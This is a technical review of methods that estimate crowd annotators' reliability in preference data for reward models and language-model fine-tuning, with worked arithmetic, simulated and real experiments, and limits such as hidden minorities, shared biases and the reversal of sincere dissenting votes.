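The quantity 2a − 1 is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who tosses a coin and −1 for someone who is always wrong. For three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, its values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the three pairwise covariances are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08.

A researcher sees only the covariances but can work backwards from them. Multiplying the first annotator's two covariances and dividing by the third gives 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, because the other two people's values cancel. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. With more annotators, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix does the same job, once the researcher has replaced the diagonal with suitable estimates. Its entries are proportional to 2a − 1 for each person, and they become the weights in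 a weighted vote:

label = sign( Σ vᵢ fᵢ )

Here fᵢ is annotator i's vote and vᵢ is their weight. In the example, the first annotator outvotes the other two by 0.8 to 0.6. The merged label is then right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a majority vote.

The best weights under these assumptions are the log-odds of each person's accuracy, and 2a − 1 approximates them well only when accuracies are close to one half. If three annotators have accuracies of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.8, weights of 2a − 1 let the two weaker ones outvote the best one by 1.2 to 0.98 when both disagree with it, and the merged label is right 96% of the time instead of 99%. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also found that their merged labels were a better starting point for the Dawid-Skene procedure than a majority vote.

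An annotator who is right only 20% of the time gets a weight proportional to −0.6, so their votes count in reverse and are then as useful as those of someone who is right 80% of the time. The weight doesn't show why the person is usually "wrong". They may be malicious, have confused the two buttons, or have different preferences.

The covariances also stay the same if we replace every accuracy a with 1 − a, so we can't use them to tell a crowd that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming most voters do better than chance. For preferences, that amounts to defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd wants.

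### Simulated crowds and robots

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) applied the Spectral Meta-Learner to robot training in *Crowd-PrefRL*. They simulated annotators who sometimes chose the clip with the lower reward, with error rates mainly between 15% and 40%. For each crowd size (7, 11 and 15), they had 100 random crowds judge clips of a simulated walker. The method's weighted labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when a crowd's members differed more in accuracy, as expected, since equal weights are best for equally accurate annotators.

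Chhan and colleagues then trained policies on three tasks with crowds of 15. For one crowd, they expected the weighted labels to have about four points less error than majority labels. Policies trained on the weighted labels earned higher returns on all three tasks, and on two of them did nearly as well as policies trained on error-free labels. For another crowd, they expected the two kinds of labels to have similar error, and the policies differed less. They suggest that small improvements in the labels add up, because each reward model influences which behaviours the crowd judges next. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from two selected crowds and ten runs per method, and the averages leave out the two best and two worst runs.

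All of these annotators were simulated, and each had to judge every pair. Real annotators usually judge only some of the pairs each. In the Apple walker experiment, nobody judged even a third of the comparisons.

### A minority that disappeared

Chhan and colleagues also tested whether the weights could reveal a minority with a different goal. Of 15 simulated annotators, 11 preferred clips in which a one-legged hopper moved forward faster, and 4 preferred clips in which it jumped higher. The researchers trained the hopper on the average of the two goals and calculated the annotators' weights from 100 pairs of clips.

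After 25,000 training steps, clips that were better for one goal tended to be slightly worse for the other, and the weights formed two groups with a boundary near zero. After 100,000 steps, the hopper had learned to do both, and clips that were better for one goal were usually better for the other too. The two groups of annotators now voted alike, so the weights no longer separated them.

With 150 annotators, 40 of them in the minority, a clustering program found two groups at the early stage and one at the later stage. When the team merged each group's early votes separately, the minority's labels matched its goal on about 99% of pairs, and the majority's labels matched its goal on all of them.

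The annotators' goals had not changed between the two tests. A minority is visible only when one clip better serves its goal and the other better serves the majority's, so high agreement late in training doesn't show that annotators want the same thing.

If each annotator gets a single weight, members of a minority whose goal is unrelated to the majority's get weights near zero, just like people who vote at random. Researchers can tell the two groups apart by checking whether the low-weight annotators agree with one another.

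| Annotators | Agreement with the majority group | Agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Random voters | 50% | 50% |
| Minority with an unrelated goal | 50% | Above 50% |
| Minority with an opposing goal | Below 50% | Above 50% |
| People who share the majority's goal but reverse the scale | Below 50% | Above 50% |

The last two rows are the same, so votes alone can't show whether people disagree with the majority or have misread the form.

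Weighting annotators doesn't always favour the larger group either. Parisi and colleagues analysed a "cartel", a group that votes for its own target. If that target is unrelated to everyone else's, the Spectral Meta-Learner gives all the weight to the group with the larger sum of (2a − 1)², where a is each member's accuracy at following their group's target. This usually protects against small cartels. But if eleven annotators follow one target with 70% accuracy and four follow an unrelated target with 95% accuracy, the sums are 11 × 0.16 = 1.76 and 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, so with enough pairs the four decide every label. The labels then match the eleven's target only about half the time, whereas a majority vote would match it about 80% of the time.

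### Trust weights inside the reward model

Another approach is to learn each annotator's reliability together with the reward. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust weight αₖ for annotator k to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ( αₖ (r(A) − r(B)) )

If A's reward is one point higher, an annotator with a trust weight of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a weight of 0 and 27% for a weight of −1.

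Researchers had already used such models to rank fixed lists of items. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the same formula to crowd comparisons and report better results than earlier methods on real and synthetic data, even when many workers vote at random or in reverse. Their method estimates a separate score for every item. Hosseini and colleagues use a neural network instead, so all the votes can train one reward model even if annotators judge different pairs.

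Multiplying all rewards and trust weights by −1 leaves every prediction unchanged, but a policy trained on the reversed rewards would learn to do the opposite of what people wanted. Hosseini and colleagues try to avoid this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for every clip, so the first update follows the larger group. After that, trust rises for annotators who agree with the rewards learned so far and falls for those who don't.

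One experiment tested this with four simulated annotators, who were reliable, random or reversed. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction over 200 runs.

| Annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

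With ten annotators and rewards starting at zero, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs if reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal and failed when reversed annotators were in the majority. The method therefore identifies the larger consistent group, which the researchers assume is right.

In robot tests with three reliable annotators and one who consistently voted in reverse, the method performed much better than the alternatives. On a task where an arm sweeps an object into a target, it succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as the next best method, while ordinary training almost never succeeded. The gap was smaller when the fourth annotator voted at random instead. The alternatives look for individual bad labels and were not built to handle a reversed annotator, so the first test suited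 the new method.

A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. In a walking test with five annotators, two of them reliable, replacing one of the three random annotators with a reversed one raised the average return after 500 comparisons from 263 to 533. This advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. It also depends on the reversed annotator having the same goal as everyone else but reporting the opposite preferences.

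### Do reliability estimates help with real annotators?

Two teams have tried reliability estimates on MultiPref, which records who cast each vote. Both count 227 annotators, although other work gives 189.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability while training a language model directly on preference pairs. For each vote, they calculate the probability that it is correct:

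w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

Here η is the annotator's estimated reliability, and p is the probability that the language model being trained assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose p is 0.2. If η is 0.9, w is 0.69 and training still favours the annotator's choice. If η is 0.6, w is 0.27 and training mostly favours the other response. The annotator's new η is the average of w over their votes.

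The method gave most MultiPref annotators high reliability scores and a smaller group much lower ones. But these scores partly measure agreement with the language model, so a careful annotator whose preferences differ from the model's will look unreliable. Cao and colleagues prove that the method finds the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, but warn that it may fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

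Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the Dawid-Skene model with three answers (A, B and tie). They discard pairs whose estimated answer is a tie, and give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. MultiPref annotators had an average reliability of 0.646, compared with about 0.33 for choosing at random among the three answers. Some scored below 0.4, but the team traced these scores mainly to people who had cast very few votes. A low score may therefore be due more to a lack of data than to an unreliable annotator.

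Both teams report better language models. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). On this benchmark, an AI judge compares the model's responses with those of a reference model.

| Team | Training data | Annotator identities | Ordinary DPO | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | MultiPref | Real | 36.7% | 41.1% |
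| Cao and colleagues | Based on UltraFeedback | None, so one imaginary annotator | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | MultiPref | Real | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Replaced by each vote's position in the list | 28.8% | 31.8% |

The gains were similar with and without real annotator identities. HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotators' identities, so Huang and colleagues treated all the votes listed first as one annotator's, all those listed second as another's, and so on, which combined the ratings of about 1,000 people into six imaginary annotators. They argue that the six still capture real differences in how people rate, but much of the benefit may come from softening or removing doubtful labels rather than from knowing who is reliable. On MultiPref, their method increased the share of pairs labelled as ties, and therefore discarded, from 12% to 29%. Shuffling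 the annotators' names and training again would show how much the identities contribute.

A higher win rate from an AI judge also can't show whether the low-scoring annotators were careless or had different tastes. The people whose votes counted for less may like the new responses less.

### What breaks the estimates?

Careless annotators look accurate when they share a bias. Suppose that three annotators always choose the longer response, two others judge quality with 90% accuracy, and length has nothing to do with quality. Because the three always agree, the Spectral Meta-Learner gives them all the weight and the careful pair none (the eigenvalue for the three is 3, against 1.28 for the pair). If researchers know about a bias, they can include it in the model. Shejole and colleagues describe a 2019 method, FactorBT, that estimates how strongly each worker responds to irrelevant features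 such as an item's position on the screen, though it can correct only for features that researchers recorded.

The scores are unreliable when annotators have **few shared votes**. The covariance of two people's votes on S shared pairs has a standard error of about 1/√S. If both are right 70% of the time, the true covariance is 0.16, and the standard error is still about 0.10 with 100 shared pairs. Two MultiPref annotators share only 2.4 pairs on average. Methods that fit all the votes together work better, but their estimate for an annotator with a handful of votes is still little better than a guess.

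**Missing identities** rule out scoring individuals, because nobody can follow one person's votes from pair to pair.

The Spectral Meta-Learner and the basic Dawid-Skene model assume that a person is equally accurate on every pair, although people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Huang and colleagues say that their scores don't penalise annotators for judging ambiguous pairs, but their model has no term for a pair's difficulty. Someone who judges many contested pairs will disagree with others more often and may get a lower score. The trust weights of Hosseini and colleagues account for difficulty better, because their formula predicts more disagreement when the rewards are close.

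### Separate answers for known groups

If researchers know which groups annotators belong to, they can stop treating disagreement between groups as error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a model in which each item has a separate correct answer for each group. An annotator either gives their own group's answer or "spams", which means answering without regard to the item. A vote therefore counts against an annotator only if it differs from their own group's answer.

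NUTMEG was tested on 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. Each of 500 items had five labels, so annotators gave about 17 labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, the Dawid-Skene model and similar methods increasingly lost the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model without groups. An analyst using MACE could mistake disagreement between the groups for unreliable annotation.

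The model depends on grouping annotators in a way that matches their preferences. Age or nationality may not predict who prefers short chatbot answers, although researchers could group annotators by how they vote instead. The model also assumes that everyone in a group has the same opinion, so it still cannot tell a lone dissenter from a spammer.

### Why reversing a sincere vote is a mistake

Reversing an annotator's votes works if the annotator recognises the better response but reports the other one, whether from malice or confusion. If the annotator sincerely disagrees with the majority, the reversed votes may represent nobody's preference.

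If most of the hopper pairs force a choice between speed and height, the four annotators who care about height get negative weights. On a pair where the hopper moves forward equally fast in both clips but jumps higher in one, the eleven who care about speed have no reason to favour either clip, so their votes split almost evenly. The four vote for the higher jump, but their negative weights turn those votes into support for the lower one. That may be enough to decide the label, even though nobody in the crowd wanted a lower jump. Reversing the four annotators' votes had helped to predict the majority's choices only because speed and height conflicted on the other pairs.

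Hosseini and colleagues warn that flipping a dissenter's votes could override valid preferences when people don't share a goal. Ignoring the votes avoids counting them toward the opposite preference, but still leaves the minority without influence. Chhan and colleagues suggest training a separate reward function for each group, or balancing the groups' goals in one policy. Either choice requires deciding how much influence each group should have, and estimates of annotators' reliability can't determine that.

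Researchers can check a dissenting annotator by asking extra questions. Repeated pairs help to identify people who vote at random, and a few pairs with an undisputed answer, such as a relevant reply against gibberish, can reveal someone who has reversed the scale. Shejole and colleagues point out that questions with known answers cost money and aren't always available, but a small number would be enough to catch a consistent reversal. An annotator who passes both checks and still votes against the majority most likely has different preferences, and researchers should not reverse their votes.
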